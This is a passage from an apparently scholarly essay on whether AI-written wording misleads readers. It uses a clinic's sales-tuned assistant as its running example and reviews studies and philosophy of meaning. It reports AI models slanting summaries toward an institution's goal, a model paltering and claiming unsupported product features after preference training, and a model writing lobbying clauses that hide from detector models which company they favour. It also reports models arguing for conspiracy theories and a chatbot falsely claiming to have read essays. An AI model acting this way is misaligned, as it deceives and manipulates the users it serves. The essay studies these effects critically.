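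Her reasoning is as good as it was before, but like the trusting reader of the three reviews, she has misjudged how the text reached her. By the leakage argument, she is still not irrational, provided she has no reason to suspect the clinic. The argument does not excuse the clinic, however. Its wording is really evidence of what sold more operations, and the clinic is taking advantage of a habit that serves readers well when writers choose their words in the ordinary way.

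Learning the purpose would give the patient a reason to ignore the choice of wording, but she might not be able to. If "no complications" also affects her through pleasant associations, knowing why the clinic chose it might not remove that effect. Optimising wording for its effect on readers is not always harmful. A hospital might test several wordings to find the one that best helps patients understand their risk, which is an effect patients want.

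### Appeals that supposedly fail once noticed

A dogwhistle is a political message with a meaning or effect that much of its audience does not recognise. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), Saul distinguishes overt dogwhistles from covert ones. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in a 2003 speech, many evangelical Christians recognised the phrase from a hymn and felt he was speaking to them. This was an overt dogwhistle because he wanted part of his audience to recognise the message. A covert dogwhistle affects people without their recognising its purpose, and Saul holds that it fails if they do recognise it.

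Saul's main example is a 1988 television advertisement that attacked the Democratic presidential candidate, Michael Dukakis, over William Horton, a convicted murderer who raped a woman while on weekend leave from a Massachusetts prison. The advertisement did not mention race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued in *The Race Card* (2001) that the advertisement made white voters' racial resentment count for more in their choice of candidate, and that this effect faded after Jesse Jackson publicly called the campaign's use of Horton racist. Her explanation was that most white Americans accepted a norm of racial equality and rejected appeals they saw as breaking it, but did not see that an implicit appeal broke it. She supported the theory with experiments and with survey data from the campaign.

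Later experiments gave different results. In 2006, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski tested the theory with more than 6,300 people. They confirmed that people tend to disapprove of explicit racial appeals, but found that implicit appeals were no more effective than explicit ones at bringing racial resentment into people's opinions. Mendelberg disputed their design in a 2008 reply. In 2018, Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek published four nationally representative experiments in which racial attitudes strongly influenced people's opinions whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many participants recognised the hostile content and were not bothered by it.

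Mendelberg may have been right about 1988 even if the theory no longer holds, because the norm may have weakened since then. Either way, exposing an appeal does not reliably reduce its effect. Exposure works when people object to what they discover, much as Holmes and colleagues' participants seemed to resist a sentence only when it brought up a stereotype. Whether a dogwhistle is covert in Saul's sense may therefore depend on the audience as well as the message. Similarly, telling the patient that the clinic's assistant always ends on good news will protect her only if she objects to that.

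### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment on the clinic's sentence would have to keep the facts identical and randomly assign readers to versions. Reversing the two halves changes both what comes last and what follows "but", so the experiment would need four versions to separate these changes, with each order joined once by "but" and once by "and". If the order matters equally with both words, readers are responding to position, but if it matters more with "but", the word itself is contributing.

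The researchers would also have to account for information that the wording leaks about the writer's views. They could tell some readers beforehand that a computer picked the sentence's wording at random. The wording would then reveal nothing about the writer's views, so if it still affected these readers, the effect would be hard to explain as a sensible inference about the writer. The warning might draw attention to the wording, so another group would have to read the sentence without the warning.

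Readers should choose between two clear options, such as booking now or waiting, before they answer any questions about awareness. The researchers should decide in advance how to classify the answers, to avoid a dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch. They should also ask a separate question about each failure of awareness.

| What readers may miss | Question | Result that would suggest they missed it |
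|---|---|---|
| The cue | Which of these four sentences did you read? | About 25% answer correctly, as they would by guessing |
| The effect | How many people who read the reversed sentence do you think chose to book? | They predict no difference although there is one |
| The purpose | What was the writer trying to achieve? | Few mention bookings, although the writer had instructions to increase them |

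A separate group should answer the question about the cue right after reading, before making any decision, to show how much the others had forgotten by the time they answered.

Looking for an effect only among readers who fail these questions is unreliable. Shanks pointed out in 2017 that any test of awareness misclassifies some people, so a group that seems unaware will include some who did notice. Their responses can make an ordinary conscious effect look like an unconscious one. A safer method is to point out the cue to a randomly chosen half of the readers before they decide. If this reduces the effect, the other half had probably not been taking the cue into account. If it makes no difference, readers may already have been aware of the cue, or they may not have wanted to resist it. Their answers to the other questions would help to show which.

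If the clinic's wording had as large an effect as "beast" and "virus" did in the two-option study, an experiment comparing two versions would need about 1,300 readers for an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that an effect of that size occurs with "but" and not with "and" would take about four times as many.

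## What AI-written text does to facts and to readers

A clinic's goal can influence a patient through its AI assistant only if the clinic's instructions change how the assistant writes and that change affects what she thinks. Researchers have good evidence that instructions change how models write, but they know less about the effect on readers, because most experiments on people have changed the facts along with the wording.

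### How a goal changes a summary

In the JANUS experiment, models summarised the same six facts about each scenario under neutral instructions and again under instructions that named an institution's goal. Giannouris and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios for each of eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers checked all 960 and revised the weak ones. The facts are invented but count as true within the scenarios. Models saw them as a shuffled list, in the same order both times, with nothing to show which ones helped the institution.

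One scenario involved a family choosing a health insurance plan. Under neutral instructions, a model wrote that the most the family could pay in a year was $8,900. When the instructions described the writer as an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join, the model wrote "just $8,900". In the neutral summary, it wrote that the plan did not cover care outside its network except in listed emergencies. In the other summary, it described the same rule as an "emergency safety net".

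Both summaries included all six facts, but the second added a claim that was not among them, that the rule kept premiums low. A model given only true facts may therefore still write something untrue.

The neutral summary was also slanted, since it ended with a warning that the family's costs would be unpredictable. JANUS measures how far a model's summary shifts from its neutral one when the model is given a goal, not how far either summary is from a fair one. If the neutral summary is too gloomy, a small shift towards the institution could make it more balanced.

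The researchers scored each pair of summaries on five measures. The averages below cover all 12 model configurations. A positive number means a shift towards the goal, except for specificity, where it means a loss of figures.

| Measure | What it compares | Average shift | Roughly what that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The shares of favourable and adverse facts included | 0.006 | A difference of one fact in about 50 summaries |
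| Emphasis | The amount of text about each side | 0.056 | Favourable facts get about 3 percentage points more of the text |
| Ordering | Which side's facts come first | 0.106 | One favourable fact moves ahead of one adverse fact |
| Specificity | How many of the original figures are missing | 0.016 | Under 2% more of the figures disappear |
| Framing | Whether the wording flatters the goal | 0.202 | One mention of a fact in five moves a step in the goal's favour |

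The ordering score shows how the method works. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs with one fact from each side. A pair scores 1 if the favourable fact comes first, 0 if the adverse fact does and ½ if both first appear in the same sentence. The shift is

average over the pairs of (score with the goal − score without it).

The ordering score counts only pairs of facts that appear in both summaries, so leaving out bad news cannot improve it. If one of the nine pairs changes from adverse-first to favourable-first and the rest stay the same, the score shifts by 1/9, or 0.11, which is close to the average shift. Because facts in the same sentence count as tied, "Recovery is slow, but the results last" would get the same score as its reverse.

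Models kept nearly all the facts, with or without a goal. With a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without one. The weakest result came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which kept 95.8% of the adverse facts with a goal and 99.2% without one. Someone checking most of these summaries against the list of facts would therefore find little wrong.

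The changes in framing were statistically significant for all 12 configurations, and the changes in ordering were significant for 11. Framing shifts ranged from 0.146 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.305 for DeepSeek v4 when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning did not consistently reduce distortion. It raised the average for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it for the 32-billion-parameter one. Effects were strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and almost absent in law for most models. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal topics prompt a more cautious style.

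The sizes of the framing shifts are less certain than their direction, because another language model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring. When the researchers checked 100 of its framing judgements by hand, they agreed with 79. When a different model scored the summaries from two of the configurations, the shifts were larger, at 0.294 instead of 0.185 and 0.315 instead of 0.234.

The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the goal. The goal version gave the model a professional role, and only the neutral version told it to use nothing but the facts provided. Removing that instruction for two models reduced the ordering shift from 0.092 to 0.071 for one and from 0.085 to 0.055 for the other.

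An instruction can also counteract much of the effect. When the researchers told the same two models to keep the goal but cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, the models' framing shifts fell by more than 60%. One model's ordering shift halved, and the other model put adverse facts slightly earlier than it had under neutral instructions. A clinic could therefore make its assistant somewhat fairer by adding two sentences to its instructions, but patients would not know whether the clinic had done so.

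### Did anyone read the summaries?

JANUS includes one test with human readers. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries, the 25 with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. Without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal, they judged which was more likely to make someone take the institution's preferred action and which gave a better impression than the facts justified.

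| Pairs | Goal summary more likely to prompt the action | Goal summary more misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 highest-scoring | 80% of judgements | 56% of judgements |
| 25 lowest-scoring | 50% | 14% |

The scores evidently capture something people can recognise as misleading. But even among the most distorted pairs, 44% of judgements did not pick the goal summary as the more misleading one, so a high score does not prove that a text misleads. The annotators could also see all six facts, and they were judging what a reader might believe rather than forming a belief from the summary alone. Nobody tested ordinary readers or asked whether they noticed the order or the wording.

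### Training a model to please people

JANUS gave models a goal in their instructions, but training can also give a model a tendency to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses ratings to make well-liked answers more likely. The title refers to Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The study counted four forms of it, including paltering.

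Their main test was a virtual shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer could see only the prices of three products and had to ask the assistant about everything else. After training, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction rating, and the researchers report that paltering increased by 57.8%. It increased much less on two other sets of questions, by 7.9% for a range of assistant roles and 4.1% for political topics. The shop was the setting where pleasing the customer could improve ratings most, so its result may not apply to assistants in general.

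The trained models also made false or unsupported claims. In a further test, the customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers checked whether the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had it. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant made this claim 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Mistaken beliefs about the products apparently did not cause the increases. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that those beliefs had changed much less than the models' claims.

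Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form of bullshit harmed the customer's eventual choice. Paltering lowered the value of the choice by 0.49 units before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it became the most harmful of the four forms. Unsupported claims lowered it by about the same amount both times, 0.58 before training and 0.53 after.

This is suggestive evidence that misleading truths can do practical damage. However, the researchers did not assign paltering at random, and their calculation had no separate term for outright falsehoods, which had become much more common. Some of the harm they attribute to paltering may therefore come from false statements in the same answers. They also call the people who made the choices "humans" in one place and "evaluators" in another, so it is not clear that real customers were involved.

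Paltering was difficult to identify. The researchers used a language model to label it, then checked the labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 people. The people hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is unsurprising, since readers have to guess what the writer knew and intended. The model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed.

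Instructions mattered here as well. In one test, assistants had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, much like the clinic's assistant. All four forms of bullshit became more common, and paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%. Asking that model to reason step by step raised its paltering by 11.5%. These models are older, but the results for newer models in JANUS also gave no sign that reasoning reliably makes a summary fairer.

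### Slanted summaries and hidden beneficiaries

A model can change the impression a text gives without being told to sell anything. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases and gave undue weight to its beginning in 10.12%.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains the scoring. A language model labels the original and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the labels counts as a change in framing. To measure emphasis, the researchers split the original into thirds and check whether the summary is clearly closer in meaning to the first third than to the middle third.

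A summary of a mixed product review could be labeled positive because it describes the complaints more gently or because it leaves them out, so a changed label does not show that only the wording changed. The first kind of summary would give the clinic's patient a cheerful account of all ten reviews, and the second would cover only three.

Alessa and colleagues found that participants were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This is among the most direct evidence that AI summaries can affect decisions. But a summary is also shorter than the original and omits details, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from wording.

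Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, studied how language models can hide the purpose of what they write. They had a model play a corporate lobbyist and draft amendments to real bills. Each amendment had to benefit a particular company without revealing which one. Other language models then tried to identify the company. When the lobbyist could revise its wording repeatedly, its success at deceiving them rose by up to 40 percentage points.

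A neutral-sounding clause can thus hide whom it is meant to help, at least from another model. People also took part in the study, but their role was to check the quality of the amendments and whether they still served the company. Fooling model detectors is weak evidence that a clause would fool legislators, who might know which companies had been lobbying them. More generally, rewording a text without changing its meaning can strongly steer language models, but this does not show that it has the same effect on people.

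### Promoting conspiracy theories with mostly true claims

The largest experiments on readers concern conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. After a written conversation with a language model that argued for or against the theory, they rated it again. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so models arguing in favour were nearly always promoting a falsehood.

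With permission to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's belief in a theory by an average of 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. In a later experiment with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6.

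This may not show how far true statements alone can lead people towards a false belief, because some of the statements were still false. The fact-checking model scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything under 40 as false. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. With about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is still roughly seven false claims for every ten conversations, and one striking false claim could account for much of the persuasion.

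The average of 4.6 points also hides a difference in how the model behaved. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If *x* is the average increase in the other 85.2% of conversations, then

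0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6,

so *x* is about 7.8 points. That fits the researchers' own finding that conversations in which the model did argue for the theory kept 64% of the earlier effect. Of the total drop of about 7.3 points, then, roughly 4 came from less persuasive arguments and 3 from the model changing sides. Costello and colleagues say that the reduction came largely from the model's failure to comply, but on these figures that accounts for a little under half.

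The 7.8 points don't isolate the effect of misleading truths either. The model may have kept arguing mainly for theories with more true evidence in their favour, which would be easier to promote. Costello and colleagues also recruited participants for the two experiments separately, instead of randomly assigning people to one instruction or the other. The average age was 59 in the earlier experiment and 48 in the later one, though age did not predict how easily people changed their minds.

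The researchers think the remaining effect came mostly from paltering. A model that cannot invent evidence can still choose suggestive facts, leave out their context or put two true statements side by side to imply a connection. As evidence, they note that the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy still raised belief by 5.1 points when the model had to be truthful, and by more than 10 when it did not. Even these conversations may have contained a false claim, though, because the accuracy score is an average.

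In the experiment, the model argued openly for its conclusion and participants knew what they were being asked to believe, whereas the patient reading the clinic's reply works out for herself that most people were pleased. The experiment therefore shows that largely accurate evidence can support a false conclusion, but not that people miss the implicatures or small words that lead them to such a conclusion.

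Participants had little sense of a slant. They rated ordinary GPT-4o about equally biased whether it had argued for a theory or against it, although it made about five times as many false claims when arguing for it. They also thought the arguments for the theories were stronger and contained more new information than those against. Participants were rating the quality of the source, so these ratings do not show whether they could tell that their own beliefs had changed, or why.

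Everyone who heard a case for a theory then had another conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. The ordinary GPT-4o had raised belief by about 12 points, and the correction lowered it by 15.4, to slightly below where it started. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments on suicide notes and the warehouse fire, in which beliefs partly survived correction. But the correction came immediately, and it worked by rebutting specific false claims. Paltering text contains no false claims, so a corrector would have to supply the missing context instead.

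Newer models differed sharply from one another in a final experiment, which again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims had the largest effect. This suggests that counting false claims is a poor way to predict how much a text will mislead. Because the models differ in many other ways, the comparison does not show that truth is more persuasive.

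### Does it help to know what the AI is trying to do?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people who already believed a theory. In the standard version, a model argued against the theory, and belief fell by 10.9 points.

Some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, so knowing the purpose clearly did not cancel the influence. This drop was not detectably different from the drop among participants who weren't told. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so the warning might have reduced the effect by a third without being detected.

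The model was meant to correct a mistaken belief, and it had good evidence. People may have seen no reason to resist, as in the later experiments on racial appeals. The patient might react differently if she learned that the assistant was meant to sell her an operation.

The model was much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned argument. Belief then fell by only 3.8 points. The model used more stories and appeals to empathy instead, but these did not make up for the missing facts. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the influence did not depend on dialogue.

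These results suggest that a model's choice of facts affects readers more than its style does. For the clinic, hiding seven reviews would then matter more than ending on good news. But the researchers removed facts and never compared two wordings of the same facts. The results are compatible with wording having a small effect, of the size found for "beast" and "virus", or no effect.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

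Experiments on writing assistants come closer to measuring whether people notice an influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the participants' answers to a later survey did too. Participants were often unaware that the assistant had a slant or had influenced them.

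*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested subjects such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most of them did not recognise the bias or its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

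As with the metaphors, many of the people who thought they were not influenced may have been right. The failed warnings are stronger evidence, because they suggest that people do not simply correct for a bias once they have heard about it. After a general warning, a writer still has to work out which suggestions are slanted and how far she has already followed them.

Neither study isolates the effect of wording, because the assistants suggested opinions and arguments as well as phrases and weren't limited to a fixed set of true facts. Writing may also have its own effect, because people can persuade themselves of a view by putting it into words. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found evidence for this. Similar suggestions had a weaker effect on participants who read them as ordinary text than on those who received them while writing. The clinic's patient is a reader, so the effect on writers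 probably overstates her risk.

Omission can influence trust as well as opinion. In *Hide or Highlight* (2025), Hyo Jin Do and Werner Geyer showed 148 people AI answers that were probably wrong in places. Removing the doubtful content, or making it vaguer, led to more trust than leaving it in and highlighting it. Some of that extra trust is reasonable, since an answer without its doubtful parts should be more accurate. But a reader who sees only the edited answer cannot tell how much the system got wrong, and she may trust the system too much next time.

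### How close the evidence comes

To show that a model's wording influences readers without their noticing, a study would have to keep the facts the same, have people read the text, and measure how aware they were of the influence. No study described in this section does all three.

| Study | Same facts in each version? | Did people read the text? | Did the researchers measure awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
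| Giannouris and colleagues | Nearly: same six supplied, but models could add claims | Only two annotators, who also saw the facts | No |
| Liang and colleagues | No: answers included false claims | People labelled texts; unclear who made the choices | No |
| Dogra and colleagues | No: the amendments themselves changed | Yes, to check their quality | No: models did the detecting |
| Alessa and colleagues | No: summaries could omit details | Yes | Not reported |
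| Costello and colleagues, truthful instructions | No: claims varied and some were false | Yes | No, only how biased the AI seemed |
| *Just the Facts* | No: arguments varied | Yes | Partly: people explained what had persuaded them |
| Jakesch and colleagues | No: suggestions added arguments | Yes, while writing | Yes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | No: suggestions added arguments | Yes, mostly while writing | Yes |
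| Do and Geyer | No: some versions removed content | Yes | No, only trust |

Together, these results still do not fill the gap. JANUS shows that a goal changes order and framing, and the writing-assistant studies show that people can miss an AI's influence, but that influence included new arguments. The experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus came closer because they kept the crime figures the same and tested what readers noticed. But researchers wrote those texts, using a vivid metaphor that a model asked for a plain summary might never produce.

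JANUS provides much of the material for a better test. Its scenarios are public, and 93% of the summaries that models wrote with a goal contain all six facts. Researchers could discard any summary that adds a claim beyond those facts, then randomly give each reader either the neutral version or the one with a goal, without the list of facts. They would then need to ask each reader what she had decided and what she had noticed.

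## Whether AI text has a communicator who means something

An experiment could show that the clinic's wording influences patients without showing that anyone meant anything by it. Grice's account of implicature assumes a writer who knows how the reader will reason and wants her to reason that way. A language model may not be such a writer, and the people who built and deployed it never saw the sentence it produced.

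### What it takes to mean something

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted, because the conductor means something by them. Grice wanted to define this second use.

Grice argued that meaning something takes more than intending to give somebody a belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, has that intention but has told the detective nothing. His plan would fail if the detective knew who left the handkerchief and why. Grice therefore required the speaker to also want the audience to recognise the intention. Herod meets this requirement when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, since he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise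 that he wants her to believe it. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, because the head would convince her whatever he intended.

To separate telling from showing, Grice compared a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr X's wife being too familiar with another man would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought that the person who drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice's definition of meaning something therefore has three conditions:

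1. The speaker intends the audience to form a belief (or to respond in some other way).
2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for forming the belief.

Under Grice's definition, a speaker does not mean an effect that works only when the audience misses the intention behind it, because nobody can intend the audience to recognise an intention while counting on them to miss it. The employee who smiles at the bridge table meets all three conditions and still conceals something, so a complete definition would need to require more openness than Grice's.

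A communicator can be open in this sense and still be dishonest. The manager who shows three reviews out of ten wants the patient to believe that most people were pleased. He also wants her to recognize that the reply is meant to convey this, and to believe it partly for that reason. He therefore means that most people were pleased, although he knows this is false.

The order of the closing sentence is harder to classify because it could work in several ways. If the patient takes the ending as the clinic's judgment that the operation is worth it, and the clinic wanted her to take it that way, the clinic means it. If the ending only cheers her up, whether or not she sees why it is there, it resembles the photograph, and the clinic has intended an effect without meaning anything by it. If it works only as long as she doesn't notice it, it resembles the handkerchief.

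The manager also wants her to book. Grice excluded such further aims from what a speaker means. If someone gives a man information to get him to do something, the speaker means only the information. A writer can therefore mean every word openly and still hide the purpose of the message.

### Telling, showing and vagueness

In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2015), Sperber and Wilson drop Grice's third condition because they find no sharp line between telling and showing. Suppose someone responds to an invitation to play squash by showing her bandaged leg. The bandage alone is weak evidence that she can't play, since it might be fake or cover a scratch. The rest of the evidence comes from her showing it in reply to the invitation. If she showed a plaster cast, her friend would need to rely less on what she intended.

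What people communicate also varies in precision. If a railway official is asked when the next train to Oxford leaves and answers "12.48" in a neutral voice, he has communicated one proposition. If he sounds urgent, he may also be suggesting that the train is about to go, that the seats are filling up or that the platform is far away, without definitely meaning any one of these. Sperber and Wilson treat the two scales as independent and give an example of each combination.

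| | Precise | Partly vague | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling** | "12.48" | "I could kill for a glass of water" | "Juliet is the sun" |
| **Some of each** | A teacher points to the tallest pupil and says "He is" | A tourist points to a view and says "What a view!" | A tourist points to a view and says "Wow!" |
| **Showing** | Pointing to a clock when asked the time | Pointing to dark clouds during a walk | Showing pictures of one's children |

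To cover the vague cases, they replace belief with "manifestness", the degree to which someone is likely to think of an idea and accept it as true. When Robert suggests a walk and Susan responds by opening the window on a grey, chilly day, many ideas become more manifest to him at once. He may give up the walk without forming the separate thought that it will rain. On this account, communicating is openly trying to make some set of ideas more manifest to somebody.

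The clinic's choice of order is similar to the official's urgent tone. It is closer to telling than to showing, because the sentence is not itself evidence that the results last. It is also fairly vague, because ending on the results makes it more manifest that the operation is worth having, that a slow recovery is normal and that patients don't regret it, without committing the clinic to any of these claims. The three reviews are closer to showing, since the patient can read for herself what the reviewers wrote.

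The scale covers only what somebody communicates openly, so it can include vague influence but not hidden influence. If Susan says "The weather is really awful!" in a hoarse voice, she reveals that she has a sore throat but doesn't communicate it. If a clinic chooses a word order to influence readers without their noticing, that influence falls outside the scale because the clinic conceals its intention. A word order that a model picked up from brochures may also fall outside it because, as with Susan's sore throat, nobody was trying to convey anything by it.

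### Does the model mean anything?

The best argument that AI text has a communicator who means something doesn't depend on a language model having intentions or beliefs in the full human sense. Without them, the model may still have an internal state that carries information about a patient's operation and reliably causes it to produce a true sentence, and the patient may learn from that sentence just as she would from a nurse. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, calls this "quasi-assertion" and sets out the case for it before rejecting it. He quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both.

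A similar argument could be made for quasi-intentions. The models in JANUS adjusted their summaries to suit an institution's goal, and people often use the word "intention" to explain this kind of behaviour.

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) describes the "attitudes objection", in which critics argue that chatbots assert nothing because they do not intend to produce speech. Likewise, ants that happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would have asserted nothing. The ant example is a weaker objection to quasi-assertion than it looks, because the ants are right by luck, whereas a good model gives the right capital reliably.

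Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, offer more specific reasons for doubt. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well with a reward model, a program that predicts what human raters will like. The score depends on the wording, not on whether the text gets a particular proposition across. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because raters like "yes". The ratings also come from hired workers, so they don't reflect what this user believes. And Grice's definition requires an aim that works through the reader's recognition of that aim, and such an aim is hard even to translate into a score for text.

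These points describe how developers train a model, but they don't settle what the training produces. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans ended up with intentions about many other things. A model might learn to anticipate what readers will conclude because doing so earns good ratings, and it would then come close to meeting Grice's first condition. Showing that it meets the other two would take more specific evidence. For example, researchers could tell a model that its reader believes a machine assembled the text at random. A communicator in Grice's sense would see no point in hinting to such a reader, so a model that hinted as often as it does to other readers would probably not be relying on the reader to recognize its intention. JANUS did not include a test like this.

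Almotahari's objection is moral rather than psychological. He argues that cooperative speakers respect their listeners, meaning that they give proper weight to what their listeners want from the conversation and act accordingly. People who receive such respect in a joint activity owe it in return. Nobody owes such respect to a language model, so the model can't have been showing it, and its speech is not cooperative. Since people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, he concludes that models cannot assert anything.

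The argument is weakest where it infers whether the model has respect from what people owe the model. He defines respect as a disposition to take the listener's goal into account, and a well-trained assistant seems to have at least an imitation of that disposition. Someone who believes the assistant really has it could accept his definition but deny that this kind of respect always creates an obligation.

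If he is right, a model might be more like a reliable clock than an informant, which would change what the patient is entitled to infer. She reasoned that the writer knew what she would conclude from three favourable reviews and did nothing to stop her, but she couldn't reason that way about a clock. She could still take the reviews as typical, but only if she had evidence that this system usually chooses them fairly.

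### Can the words mean something if nobody does?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that chatbot text has even literal meaning. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the required intentions. For example, if Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

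"Recovery is slow" has the same problem, because its truth depends on what the recovery is compared with. Six weeks is slow after a tooth extraction but quick after a hip replacement. If only a speaker's intention could determine the comparison and there were no speaker, the clinic's sentence would be neither true nor false, and no AI text could be literally true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text.

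The dispute arises because three plausible claims cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, meaningful text requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. Other philosophers credit chatbots with intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept that the text is meaningful and that chatbots lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaningful text requires them.

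Their best argument comes from human mistakes. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The words had a public meaning that the doctor did not intend. In another version, he accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." It would be bizarre to tell the nurse she had only imagined an instruction.

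They add that critics of chatbots also rely on such meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT praised her essays, claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, although it had not retrieved the essays. Its statements had to mean something for anyone to call them false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case that supports the opposite view. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take "bat" in the sense that makes the statement true.

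The two cases may be compatible. Sita's intention determines which of two unrelated words that sound alike she is using, whereas the doctor's words and gesture leave only one natural reading. The clinic's sentence is more like the doctor's, because the patient has asked about one operation and her question suggests a comparison with similar operations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which a model's answer takes a meaning from the user's question. With the question as context, the clinic's sentence is definite enough to be true or false, even if nobody meant it.

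But public meaning of this kind covers only what the words and the setting supply. It can include the contrast in "but", which is part of the word's meaning. The claim that most patients were pleased is not obviously included, because no sentence states it and Grice's theory traces it to a speaker. If there is no speaker, nobody implied that claim, even though the patient inferred it.

### The people behind the text

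Perhaps the speaker is a person or company communicating through the model. This seems right for simpler systems, such as a bank's form letters and a station's automatic signs, which deliver messages their designers arranged. Several philosophers argue that such systems speak as proxies for the people behind them. The bank's designers can address customers they have never met, just as the author of a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you" can address passing motorists.

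Stone and Stojnić argue that this explanation fails for chatbots, because no designer decides what information a reply should convey or which words should convey it. This is a strong objection to treating the developer as the communicator, but a weaker one to treating the clinic as the communicator. The manager who told the assistant to show only three reviews chose the content and knew what patients would conclude, so he communicated the misleading suggestion, just as a bank communicates what its form letter says.

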